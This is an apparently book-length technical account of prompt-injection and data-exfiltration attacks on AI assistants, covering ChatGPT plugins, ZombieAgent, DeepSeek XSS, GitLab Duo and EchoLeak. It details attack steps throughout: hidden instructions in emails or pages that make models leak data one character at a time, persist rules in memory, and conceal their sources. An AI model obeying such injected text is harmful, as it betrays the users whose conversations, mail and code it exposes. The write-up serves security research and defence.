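A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue (GitHub's term for a bug report or request) without being asked, apparently by accident. The subject reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and a few hours later OpenAI took the Chat with Code plugin out of the store because it did not require confirmation. Rehberger had already written to OpenAI about such problems at least four times, with little result.

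The removal enforced a store rule against one plugin, but others remained open to the same attack. Rehberger had been contacting developers individually, but some never replied and some contact pages no longer existed. He argued that OpenAI should fix the problem in ChatGPT itself instead of leaving it to each developer.

### Login errors that needed no injection

Some plugin flaws from the same period had similar effects but didn't depend on anything the model read. Salt Labs, the research division of Salt Security, found three kinds in June 2023, all in the way plugins handled logins.

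The first was in ChatGPT. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Plugin Vulnerabilities Exposed Data, Accounts* explains that an attacker could send a victim a crafted link that installed any plugin the attacker chose, with the attacker's credentials and without the victim's approval. The plugin could then receive what the victim typed. ChatGPT did not check that the user had started the installation, which makes the flaw close to ordinary CSRF.

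The second flaw was in PluginLab, a framework for building plugins. According to Salt Security, PluginLab did not properly authenticate users, so an attacker could submit someone else's user ID and receive a code representing that person. With AskTheCode, a plugin built on PluginLab, the code gave access to the victim's GitHub account. The third flaw let attackers steal credentials by changing the address a plugin sent users to after they logged in. PluginLab and Kesem AI, another plugin provider, fixed their flaws, and TechTarget reported that Salt Labs had seen no sign of anyone exploiting them.

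AskTheCode and Chat with Code both put private repositories at risk, but they needed different fixes. The attack on AskTheCode stops working once PluginLab checks who is requesting an authorization code, regardless of what the model does. Chat with Code already identified the user's account correctly, but it had no way to distinguish the user's requests from those that came from a web page the user had asked ChatGPT to read.

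### Stolen text in an image address

ChatGPT could also leak data without a plugin to send it. It formats its replies in Markdown, a notation in which an image reference contains a web address. In early 2023 the chat page loaded these images automatically. If an injection made ChatGPT put a summary of the conversation in the address, loading the image sent the summary to the attacker, just as loading the image in Ines's email summary revealed the day of her appointment.

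Roman Samoilenko discovered this leak at the end of March 2023. Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes Samoilenko's attack, which used a single-pixel image and a web page that added instructions to whatever a visitor copied from it. The visitor would then paste the text into ChatGPT without noticing the instructions. Rehberger found the same leak independently a few days later. In *ChatGPT Plugins*, he showed that a plugin could deliver the instructions instead, by fetching a web page or a YouTube transcript. His image sent out text from earlier in the chat, including something that looked like a password.

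Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 April 2023 and pointed out that plugins would let outsiders exploit it remotely. OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes. Microsoft received the same report about Bing Chat. Rehberger recalls in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that Microsoft fixed the problem in May with a Content-Security-Policy header, which tells the browser where a page may load images from.

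The CVE Program defines a vulnerability by its effect, and a stranger who can read someone's conversation has breached its confidentiality. That is true even though OpenAI was right that the software was doing what its programmers intended. OpenAI's answer was easier to defend when victims had to paste in the injected text than after a plugin could fetch it. Researchers have since found dozens of similar leaks in other products, including EchoLeak, in which an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data.

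### OpenAI's URL check

OpenAI changed course in December 2023. The chat page began sending each image's address to an OpenAI server before loading the image, as Rehberger describes in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. If the server classified the address as unsafe, the browser did not request the image. Willison (2023) welcomed the change but found it odd that OpenAI had not simply blocked all images from outside sites.

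The check, called `url_safe`, still let some data through. Rehberger set up 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT displayed the images from nine of them. He sent the word "hi" to his server by loading one image per letter. He could not work out why the check accepted the image for "a" but rejected the one for "d", because OpenAI had not published its criteria. The method was slow, and both the user and OpenAI were more likely to notice it. The iPhone app had no check, because OpenAI had to add it to each version of ChatGPT separately.

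ChatGPT could make web requests by opening pages as well as by loading images, and *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) applied the one-character method to opening pages. ChatGPT would open at most ten addresses per prompt, so an attacker could extract only ten characters at a time. The paper predicted that attackers and defenders would keep countering each other for as long as ChatGPT could open any address it was given.

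Researchers at the security company Tenable found another gap in the check, which always approved addresses belonging to Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bing gives each page in its index a Bing link that forwards visitors to the real site, so an attacker whose page was indexed could use that link to get past the check. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) records that the company reported this in December 2024 and asked for updates six times by early March. OpenAI had not fixed it when Tenable published.

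### Connectors and ZombieAgent

OpenAI wound down plugins in 2024. From 19 March, users could no longer install them or start new conversations with them, according to an article reproduced by Vulners, a vulnerability database. Connectors, which succeeded plugins, link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub.

In the 2023 attack, WebPilot supplied the hostile text and Zapier supplied the private data. A Gmail connector can supply both, because the mailbox contains the user's private messages as well as email from strangers. Rehberger had raised this possibility while testing Chat with Code. An attacker can therefore send an email and wait for the victim to ask ChatGPT about their mail, instead of waiting for them to open a particular web page.

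Radware, a security company, demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in 2025 and called it ShadowLeak. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) reports that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in early August. OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had been given, which should have prevented it from attaching stolen text.

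Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how Zvika Babo, one of its researchers, got around this rule with ready-made web addresses. The attacker sends an email containing instructions hidden from the human reader and a list of addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. When the victim asks ChatGPT to do something in Gmail, it reads the email, finds the private data and opens the addresses that spell it out. This complies with OpenAI's rule because ChatGPT never changes an address, but the attacker can read the data from the order of the requests.

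Requests may arrive out of order, so Babo gave each character a separate address for every position in the message. For a block of b characters, the attacker needs

26b + 10b = 36b

addresses for letters and digits, or 360 for a block of ten, plus those for spaces. This is tedious for a person but trivial for a program. The requests come from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser plays no part in them, and the data is gone before the victim sees an answer.

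Babo also made the attack last beyond one conversation by using ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user between chats. OpenAI had tried to prevent this with two restrictions. ChatGPT could not use memory after using a connector in the same chat, and it could not open an attacker's addresses from memory. But it could read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. Babo put instructions in a file, and when a victim shared the file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT saved two rules to memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message and follow its instructions. The second was to remember any sensitive information the user mentioned. The attacker's addresses were in the email rather than in memory, so the second restriction did not apply.

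In another version, ChatGPT sent email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which automatically mailed the same instructions to those people. Babo also changed a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. That attack violates integrity without leaking any data.

Babo reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles vulnerability reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced the attack on 8 January. OpenAI still took almost twelve weeks to fix it, but no longer dismissed this kind of leak as a feature.

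### Only addresses that are already public

Later that month, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explained a stricter check. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web without access to users' conversations. ChatGPT may automatically open an address that the crawler has already seen, because an address published before the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. For any other address, ChatGPT either looks for a different source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI chose to check whole addresses rather than trust particular sites partly because of forwarding links, the weakness that Tenable had used.

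This stops an attacker from having ChatGPT put a summary in a new address, but it does not fully stop the one-character method. Rehberger points out that anyone with a large blog probably has 36 pages in the index, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. With thousands of pages, each could stand for a whole word. He suggests refusing to open the same address twice in a session, or keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes so that a repeated visit does not reach the attacker's server. Either would make long messages harder to send, though an attacker could still extract a little data.

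OpenAI says that most attacks of this kind on ChatGPT fail earlier, because the model refuses to follow the instructions. *The Framing Gap*, a study from August 2026, gives some support to the claim that the product is hard to attack. ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, whereas a model reached directly through its API leaked in up to 100 per cent of trials. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they did not say which of its defences explained the difference.

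### What user confirmation can and cannot do

Zapier's repair, OpenAI's store rule and the warning about unverified links all depend on the user to refuse. Confirmation can stop an attack even when the model fully follows the injected text, provided that ordinary software requests the confirmation and blocks the action until the user approves it. If the model is responsible for requesting confirmation, an attacker can instruct it not to, as Rehberger did.

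People are most likely to refuse a request that has nothing to do with what they asked for. Someone who wants a summary of a web page has good reason to be suspicious if ChatGPT asks to make all their repositories public. ZombieAgent is harder for the victim to catch, because they have just asked for help with Gmail and would expect ChatGPT to read the inbox.

Confirmation prompts also have to cover the right actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes one setting that requires approval before ChatGPT reads or changes anything in a connected service, and another that requires it only before changes. By default, ChatGPT approves actions it classes as low-risk, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT*. If Rehberger is right about reads, a user who lets ChatGPT read without approval relies on other defences to keep the data from leaking.

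Asking users to confirm every action has drawbacks. In *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT*, a post on Zapier's forum, Wojciech (2025) complained that having to do so made the tool unproductive. Another user, in a request to OpenAI titled *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, wanted fewer prompts when ChatGPT updated project notes, and mentioned approving them every time. These are only two users, but the second shows how approving prompts can become a habit. OpenAI says it keeps its link warnings rare for the same reason, because frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking.

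If ChatGPT doesn't ask users first, they are unlikely to spot the leak in its answer. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested agents that automatically preview web addresses, in a system run entirely on the researchers' own machines. The attack made the agent send out an unintended request about 89 per cent of the time. Safety checks that looked only at the agent's answer missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks. The researchers recommend monitoring network traffic instead.

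### Routes outside the URL check

Several leaks that researchers disclosed later in 2026 did not involve opening a web page. ChatGPT can write and run code in an isolated environment that is not supposed to have direct internet access. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) revealed a hidden connection from this environment to the outside. A single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send messages and uploaded files through this connection without asking the user.

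Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research described another route on 8 September. ChatGPT's code got software packages from an internal OpenAI service that different users' environments shared. Code in any of these environments could attach short notes to an item in the service and read notes left by others. An attacker could therefore leave a command in a note from their own ChatGPT account.

The victim's ChatGPT first had to receive an instruction to look for such commands. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to deliver it: a prompt that the victim pastes, a shared conversation, or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured by another user). When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also carried out the command. In the demonstration, it read email through the victim's Gmail connector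 and left the result for the attacker to collect. The only visible sign was a label beside the answer. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) notes that the label appeared in the record only after ChatGPT had read the mail. OpenAI has since shut down the shared service.

OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode for people at higher risk, and began rolling it out to personal accounts in June 2026. The setting turns off many features that could leak data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, from OpenAI, explains that ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of web pages. On personal accounts, it can still use data already copied from a connected service, but it cannot query the service live or change anything there, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. Injected text can still distort ChatGPT's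 answers. Willison (2026) approved of the design, which removes the trifecta's third element, communication with the outside world.

Check Point found a way around this too. When ChatGPT previews a web page it has written, it runs the page in a sandbox meant to keep the page from contacting other sites. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT intercepted the page's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's settings still allowed pop-ups. The page could create another frame inside the preview to get an unrestricted version of the browser's pop-up function, then open a window outside the sandbox. That window could send chat data to an attacker, and in the desktop app the victim did not have to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

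## DeepSeek's chat page and script injected through model output

In most of the attacks on ChatGPT, the model had to fetch private data and then send it out. If a chat page runs scripts that appear in the model's replies, the model only has to write a script, which the victim's browser then runs to fetch and send the data.

### Origins, session tokens and cross-site scripting

A web page can contain small programs, called scripts, which the browser runs when it displays the page. On a chat page, scripts send the user's message to the server and add the reply to the screen. Browsers give scripts a good deal of freedom but must keep a script on one site away from the user's data on another, which they do mainly by comparing origins. *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, defines an origin as the scheme (usually "https"), host (the full name of the site) and port (a number that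 most addresses leave out) of a web address. All three must match, so a script at chat.example.com cannot normally read a page at mail.example.com.

Within its own origin, a script can read everything on the page and any script-accessible data the site has stored in the browser, and it can send requests to the site as the user. The stored data often includes the session token, a long random string that the site issues at login and then accepts in place of the password. Anyone who copies the token can use the account from another computer until the token expires. Some sites keep the token in a cookie, which they can mark HttpOnly so that scripts cannot read it. Others keep it in local storage, which has no such protection.

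The standard example of cross-site scripting (XSS) is a forum that inserts comments into its pages unchanged. If someone posts a comment with a script in it, every reader's browser runs the script with the forum's origin. Chrome for Developers' *Content Security Policy* explains that the browser can't tell an injected script from one that belongs to the site. XSS is more powerful than cross-site request forgery because a script running on a bank's own page can read the bank's responses, including the secret value that protects the transfer form.

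The attacker still has to get the script into someone else's browser. If it runs only for the person who typed it, testers call it self-XSS, and companies often dismiss it because users can already do as they like in their own accounts.

### A list of test strings

In November 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new model, R1-Lite. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes how Johann Rehberger tried it on DeepSeek's chat page. He asked for a bulleted list of the short strings that testers use to check websites for XSS, a request he often makes when trying such products. The model wrote the list, and scripts from it began to run in his browser. At least one string contained an iframe, an element that embeds one page inside another, and the chat page rendered it as HTML instead of displaying it as text.

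So far Rehberger had attacked only his own account. He searched the browser's storage and found that a single value, `userToken`, was enough to take over a session. It was in local storage for chat.deepseek.com, the origin where the script ran. DeepSeek also let users upload documents, so a stranger's text could reach the model. Rehberger combined these facts into an attack:

1. The attacker encodes a script as a string of ordinary letters and digits, and puts it in a text file with an instruction to decode it and write out only the result.
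2. The victim uploads the file to DeepSeek.
3. The model follows the instruction, and its reply contains an iframe with the script inside.
4. The chat page inserts the reply as HTML, the language of web pages, and the browser runs the script.
5. The script reads the victim's session token.

Rehberger's published script showed the token in a pop-up. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the attack as sending the token to the attacker, but Rehberger left that step out and said it would be easy to add. The attack probably would have worked equally well if the victim had pasted in text copied from a hostile page instead of uploading a file.

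Rehberger could not find a DeepSeek channel for security reports, so he used the app's general contact form. He says he reported the flaw promptly and DeepSeek fixed it a day later, but he gives no calendar dates.

The decisive error was in the code that put the model's reply on the page, not in the model's response to Rehberger's request for the list. A web developer might well want such a list, and a chat page should be able to display it like any other code. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) cites DeepSeek to show why developers need to encode a model's output before displaying it. A better-trained model might have refused to decode the file, but the page would still have run any script that arrived by another route.

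### A script in a payment reference

Unlike the forum in the standard example, the model could decode the script. Rehberger had encoded it because firewalls and models often reject obvious scripts. A filter that checks the uploaded file finds only letters and digits, because the script does not exist until the model writes it.

*Banking AI XSS* (2026), from the security company Positive Security, describes a more elaborate use of this ability. The company's researchers were testing their own business bank's chatbot, which could look up transactions and add payees. They asked it to add a payee whose name contained an HTML tag, and within two minutes they had a script running on the bank's page. The script could send requests to the bank as the customer, and only the bank's extra login checks prevented it from emptying the account. The researchers used it only to look up the customer's email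 address.

To show that an outsider could exploit this, the researchers hid the script in a PDF invoice as white text. They also tried bank transfers, which a victim receives without doing anything. The reference on a European transfer is limited to 140 characters and cannot contain the angle brackets that HTML needs, so XSS through a reference would be very unlikely on an ordinary banking page. The researchers replaced the forbidden characters with codes, split the script between two one-cent transfers, and relied on the chatbot to reassemble it when the customer asked for a list of transactions. In their recorded demonstration, the customer's request repeated some of the instructions, so they did not quite show the attack working from the transfers alone. They did this because they did not want to send too many strange payments through a live banking system.

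The bank at first classified the flaw as self-XSS, saying it affected only the researchers' own account. That would have been a fair description of the payee trick alone, but not of the invoice or the transfers. The bank accepted the report after the researchers explained this.

### The same pop-up on another domain

In September 2025 another XSS flaw in DeepSeek appeared on the public CVE list. MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) records that script ran on run-html-chat.deepseeksvc.com, a separate domain for running HTML from users' chats. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored the flaw 8.8. But the record is tagged "disputed", with a note that some third parties consider this intended behaviour.

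A user who asks a model for a small game or an interactive chart wants to see it work, and for that the browser has to run the model's script. Running it on a separate domain gives it a different origin from the chat page. The browser's rules then limit what an attacker's script can do:

| What the script can do | On chat.deepseek.com (2024) | On run-html-chat.deepseeksvc.com (2025) |
|---|---|---|
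| Show a pop-up | Yes | Yes |
| Show a fake login form | Yes, as part of the chat page | Yes, but only on the separate domain |
| Read the session token from the chat page's storage | Yes | No |
| Read old chats or send messages as the user | Yes | No |

A tester who sees a pop-up can't tell the two cases apart. In February 2025, GitHub user 0xSaikat reported a pop-up on DeepSeek in *XSS Vulnerability in DeepSeek AI* and warned of hijacked sessions, but did not say which domain the script ran on. Google gets many such reports because it displays users' pages and files on "sandbox domains" such as googleusercontent.com. In *When reporting XSS, don't use alert(1)*, Google asks testers to make the pop-up show the domain instead of the customary number 1. Google pays no reward for a script that runs on the domain that displays translated pages. According to its *XSS in sandbox domains*, the company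 will treat such a script as a bug only if the tester can describe an attack that reaches sensitive user data.

By that standard, the public record for CVE-2025-26210 describes a feature. The score of 8.8 is based on serious damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the record lists no private data that the script could read. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) shows that the score fell from 9.8 on 8 September, when the assessment changed to require some action by the victim but kept the same assumed damage. Showing that the script could reach the chat page's data would justify a high score, whatever DeepSeek intended the domain for.

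The record is also confusing about which product has the flaw. GCVE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) lists the models R1, V2 and V3 as vulnerable, although the script ran on a website that someone running V3 in other software never uses. MITRE's *CVE-2025-63872* (2025), from December, has a similar problem. The entry, which is not disputed, describes script in DeepSeek V3.2 that runs through SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. Its score of only 6.1 is based on an assumption of limited damage, which readers cannot check because the record does not name the domain.

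An earlier DeepSeek preview had less separation. In *DOM-Based XSS Vulnerability Disclosure*, iownrena describes a flaw that came to light on 31 January 2025, in which a page on cdn.deepseek.com would run any HTML that another page sent to it. iownrena lists the flaw as resolved. The page had a different origin from chat.deepseek.com, so its scripts could not read the token in the chat page's storage. But browsers treat subdomains of one registered domain as the same "site", as web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains, and some protections for cookies apply only between sites. A site can also set a cookie that all its subdomains share. A separate registered domain such as deepseeksvc.com avoids both problems.

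### Escaping

The most direct way to stop XSS is to escape the model's output, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML with codes that display them. The browser then shows a script tag as text instead of running it. Positive Security reported the flaw in its bank's chatbot on 13 July 2026, and two days later the chatbot appeared to be escaping every reply.

Before that, only some tags had come back escaped, and the researchers found that starting with a short, simple tag made the rest more likely to work. This suggests that whether a tag was escaped depended on what the model generated. Escaping is only reliable if ordinary code applies it to every reply.

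The code must also suit the place where the text appears. A terminal, the window where programmers type commands, ignores HTML but acts on certain invisible control characters. Rehberger describes an attack in which injected text made a model write these characters, which could leak data or put text on the user's clipboard. The remedy is to display each control character as a visible symbol.

Escaping doesn't change what the text says, so a false warning still reaches the user, who can still copy a dangerous address into the browser by hand. A product that only escapes output also loses useful formatting such as headings, tables and links. Most chat products therefore convert the model's Markdown into HTML, which can create live links and images even on a page that escapes any HTML the model wrote itself.

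### Sanitising, and the theft of code through GitLab Duo

A page that accepts some HTML can pass it through a sanitiser, a program that removes the dangerous parts. GitLab did this with replies from its assistant, Duo. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* shows that an attacker could still use the HTML that remained.

Duo could access everything its user could, including private projects. To answer a question about a page, it also read the comments, descriptions and source code there, some of which strangers might have written. Researchers at Legit Security, which sells tools for securing software development, hid instructions in all these places, sometimes as white text, and Duo followed them every time.

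The researchers then found that Duo's replies could contain working HTML. The page displayed each answer line by line as it arrived, and they concluded that the browser could start treating a tag as HTML before it was clear whether the tag belonged to a block of sample code. Before display, the answer went through DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser that blocks most XSS but by default keeps images, forms and links.

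An image was enough to leak private code through Duo. The attacker hides instructions in a merge request (a proposed code change) in a public project. A victim who also works on a private project asks Duo about the public one. Duo follows the instructions, looks up a merge request in the private project and encodes its code changes. It adds them to the address of an image on the attacker's server and puts the image in its reply. When the victim's browser requests the image, it sends the code to the attacker. The same method had leaked ChatGPT conversations two years earlier.

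DOMPurify had worked as designed, since the attack used an image rather than a script. A successful XSS attack might have given the attacker the victim's whole session, whereas this one could take only what Duo could look up. Legit Security points out that the same method could still leak confidential bug reports, including details of vulnerabilities that a company had not yet fixed.

Legit Security reported the attack on 12 February 2025. GitLab acknowledged both the HTML injection and the prompt injection as security issues. Its patch stops Duo from displaying tags such as images and forms that point to domains outside gitlab.com. The researchers had also made Duo recommend a malicious software package and describe a harmful merge request as safe, which a sanitiser cannot catch because neither attack needs HTML.

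### A separate domain

Sanitising doesn't work for a preview that is supposed to run scripts, because it would remove them. Serving the preview from a separate domain lets the scripts run but keeps them away from the user's account. An iframe's `sandbox` attribute can also isolate the content without a new domain, normally by giving it its own origin.

Developers can undo this isolation by accident. Open WebUI, a self-hosted platform for chatting with AI models, displayed HTML from chats in a sandboxed iframe but let the content run scripts and keep the application's origin. According to the advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Open WebUI has stored XSS via the HTML renedering view*, this largely cancelled the sandbox, and a script in the preview could read the user's session token and send it away. An attacker could deliver the script in a file that the victim uploaded or a shared chat that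 the victim copied. The advisory describes such an attack as unlikely, but OSV's *CVE-2026-45303* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 7.7. Version 0.6.5 fixed it.

In August 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-70486* (2026) described the same two settings in another Open WebUI preview, for files on a server, where a script could again take over the victim's account. The word "sandbox" in a product's code or documentation is therefore weak evidence that the product is safe. Open WebUI's previews shared an origin with the account, unlike DeepSeek's disputed preview.

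Correctly separating the preview from the chat page protects only the data held by the chat page. If a user asks for a chart of their spending, the model writes the figures into the preview, where an injected script can read them, so the preview must also be blocked from contacting other sites. Check Point's bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode got around a restriction of this kind by opening a window outside the preview.

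### Content security policy and Quarkslab's chain

A content security policy is a site's list of permitted sources for scripts, images and other material. The site sends the list with the page, and the browser blocks anything from elsewhere. A strict policy also blocks scripts written directly into the page, which most XSS attacks rely on, so it can limit the damage when the code that displays a model's reply has a flaw.

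W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* standard warns that such a policy is "not intended as a first line of defense" and does not replace careful output encoding. An attacker who can place material on a permitted source may bypass the policy. The policy also doesn't normally stop a user from clicking a link to another site, and it has no effect on misleading text.

Quarkslab, a security company, attacked a customer's live product that had neither properly escaped replies nor an adequate policy. To keep the customer's identity secret, it published a reconstruction with an invented medical assistant. The attack began with an ordinary patient account and ended with control of the whole platform:

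1. The attacker asks the chatbot a question and tells it to include an iframe containing a script in its answer.
2. The page displays the answer without escaping it, and the script runs in the attacker's own browser. At this stage it is only self-XSS.
3. The attacker finds that every conversation has a predictable web address, and that the server shows a conversation to any logged-in user without checking who owns it.
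4. The attacker sends the address of the conversation to an administrator.
5. The administrator opens it, and the script runs in the administrator's session.
6. The script reads the session token from a cookie that the developers had not marked HttpOnly, and sends it to the attacker, who can now use the platform as the administrator.

The injection was direct, since the attacker typed it. The server saved the model's answer with the script in it, so the administrator did not have to ask the chatbot anything to receive the script. Saving output this way can turn a prompt that affects only its author's chat into an attack on someone else.

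If the server had checked who owned the conversation, the attacker could have achieved only self-XSS. If the cookie had been HttpOnly, the script could not have copied the token, though it could still have acted as the administrator while the page was open. Quarkslab mainly recommended treating the model as untrusted and encoding every response before displaying it. It also advised a strict content security policy and ownership checks on conversations.

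### ChatGPhish and links that need no script

Even if all these defences work, the page can still contain a clickable link. In May 2026 the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, an attack that uses such links in fake messages from ChatGPT. The attacker adds instructions to a normal web page, such as a project description on GitHub. The victim opens the page in Firefox and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT writes a genuine summary, then adds a notice that someone has connected a new device to the victim's account, with a link to the attacker's site.

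No script runs, and the attacker does not get the session token from ChatGPT's page. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) stresses that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself. The attack works only if the victim believes the alert comes from OpenAI, and nothing beside the link shows that its address came from the summarized web page. If the victim enters a password on the attacker's site, the attacker may still get the account.

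Permiso also had ChatGPT display a QR code in place of the link. Scanning it with a phone bypasses the checks on the user's computer, where hovering over a link shows where it leads and a password manager may detect that the site is unfamiliar. Loading the image also revealed the victim's IP address and the time of the summary to the attacker's server. That is much less than the image leaks that stole conversations, but it is enough to confirm that someone has read a particular page through ChatGPT.

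Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd on 29 April 2026, under a title that mentioned XSS. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the issue from the details given. On 1 May, Permiso sent a fuller report, whose title mentioned data leakage and phishing but not XSS. That report was first labelled "not applicable" and later a duplicate of an earlier one. The duplicate label shows that someone else had already reported the issue, but not whether OpenAI considered it a vulnerability.

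The small leak from the images fits the CVE Program's definition more easily than the fake alert does. The alert is false text, and without a live link it would be a content issue. Permiso's stronger complaint is that the chat page turns a web address supplied by a stranger into a working link in ChatGPT's own reply. According to Rehberger, Amazon dealt with a data leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links. Doing the same in an assistant that people use to search the web would make it much less useful. Permiso instead wants the page to separate what ChatGPT writes more clearly from what it takes from a web page, which would keep the link but show users where it came from.

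## EchoLeak, an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that someone outside a company could exploit by emailing an employee. The employee did not have to open the email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, the answer could send company data to the outsider's server. ChatGPhish, by contrast, works only on people who ask ChatGPT about a page that contains the attacker's text.

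Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, discovered the flaw, CVE-2025-32711. The attack sent data out in the URL of an image, as the attacks on ChatGPT had in 2023. Microsoft had several defences in place by 2025, but the email got past all of them.

### How an outsider's email ends up beside a company's files

Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Its model has no built-in information about a particular company, so the product looks up material for each question and gives it to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to Aim Labs' own report, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot queries Microsoft Graph. This service reaches the user's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files and Teams chats, and the company's internal SharePoint sites. Copilot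 puts whatever seems relevant into the model's input together with the question.

Systems of this kind usually split documents into chunks and turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They embed the question in the same way and fetch the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. Microsoft has not published how Copilot searches, and Ravia assumed for simplicity that it works like this.

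Copilot can read only what the user can read. This stops an employee from using it to open a colleague's files, but Copilot can still read text that outsiders wrote. Someone in the finance department may have access to the plans for an acquisition and also receive email from strangers. If part of a stranger's email and a page of the plans both look relevant to a question, the model receives them in one string. The email can then refer to the plans, even though its author has never seen them.

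The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask, and a short email would be close to only a few possible questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote one long email that posed as a collection of guides on topics such as onboarding new employees, common HR questions and leave of absence. It repeated the same instructions under each heading, so each chunk was close to a different group of questions. Ravia calls this RAG spraying.

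Aim Labs also considered using many copies of the text, each with random character changes, so that Copilot might retrieve one for a wider range of questions. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, such changes lowered the similarity between a passage and its altered copy to as little as 0.7, where identical texts score 1. Greeting card messages and the philosophy of science scored higher than that. A language model should still be able to interpret the altered copies. But the team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and the unaltered text was enough. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

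### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The finished attack went through five steps:

1. The email passes Microsoft's injection classifier, a machine-learning model that looks for text meant to take over an AI system. The email reads like a request to its human recipient and never mentions AI or Copilot. The defence that failed here was a model.
2. The employee asks a question, and Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal documents. Ordinary software could have kept outside mail away from those documents, but by default it did not.
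3. The email tells its reader to pick out the most sensitive information available and attach it to an address on the attacker's server. The model obeys, although its training and system prompt should make it disregard orders in retrieved text. This was another model defence.
4. The model writes the address into its answer as an image. Copilot's software removes outside links and images, but it recognises only the usual Markdown form, in which the address directly follows the text. The attacker has asked for the less common reference form, which puts the address on a separate line. The filter that missed it was ordinary software.
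5. The browser tries to load the image. The page's content security policy blocks images from unknown sites but permits those from Microsoft Teams, and one Teams address will fetch any other address that someone adds to it. The browser contacts Teams, and Teams contacts the attacker's server, with the data in the address. This defence was ordinary software too.

Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, and seeing the email listed might have made the employee suspicious. This safeguard also depended on the model, so the email asked its reader never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out.

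Aim Labs found two weaker versions of the attack before the one that used the Teams address. One used a reference-style link, which got past the filter just as the image did, but the employee had to click it. The other went through SharePoint, which the policy also permitted, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

Nobody could have guaranteed that the classifier or the model would resist every wording, but a tester could have found the specific gaps in the ordinary software by trying each form of Markdown and each permitted domain. A filter that recognised reference-style Markdown would have stopped both the link and the image. A stricter content security policy would have stopped the image but not the link.

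It is unclear whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, but according to Aim Security's Q&A page *EchoLeak*, companies could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If so, Copilot offered the separation missing from step 2, but customers had to turn it on.

### Five months from report to publication

Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 April and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, and CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment three days later.

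INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the CVE record first classified EchoLeak as CWE-77, command injection. The record now lists CWE-74, the broader type that also covers the flaw in LangChain's calculator. Readers can't tell from either label that the data left through an image.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) credit Aim Labs with the discovery, although some websites credit Reddy and Gujral themselves. Their *EchoLeak* is a later case study from George Washington University that matches each step of the attack with the defence it bypassed and recommends repairs.

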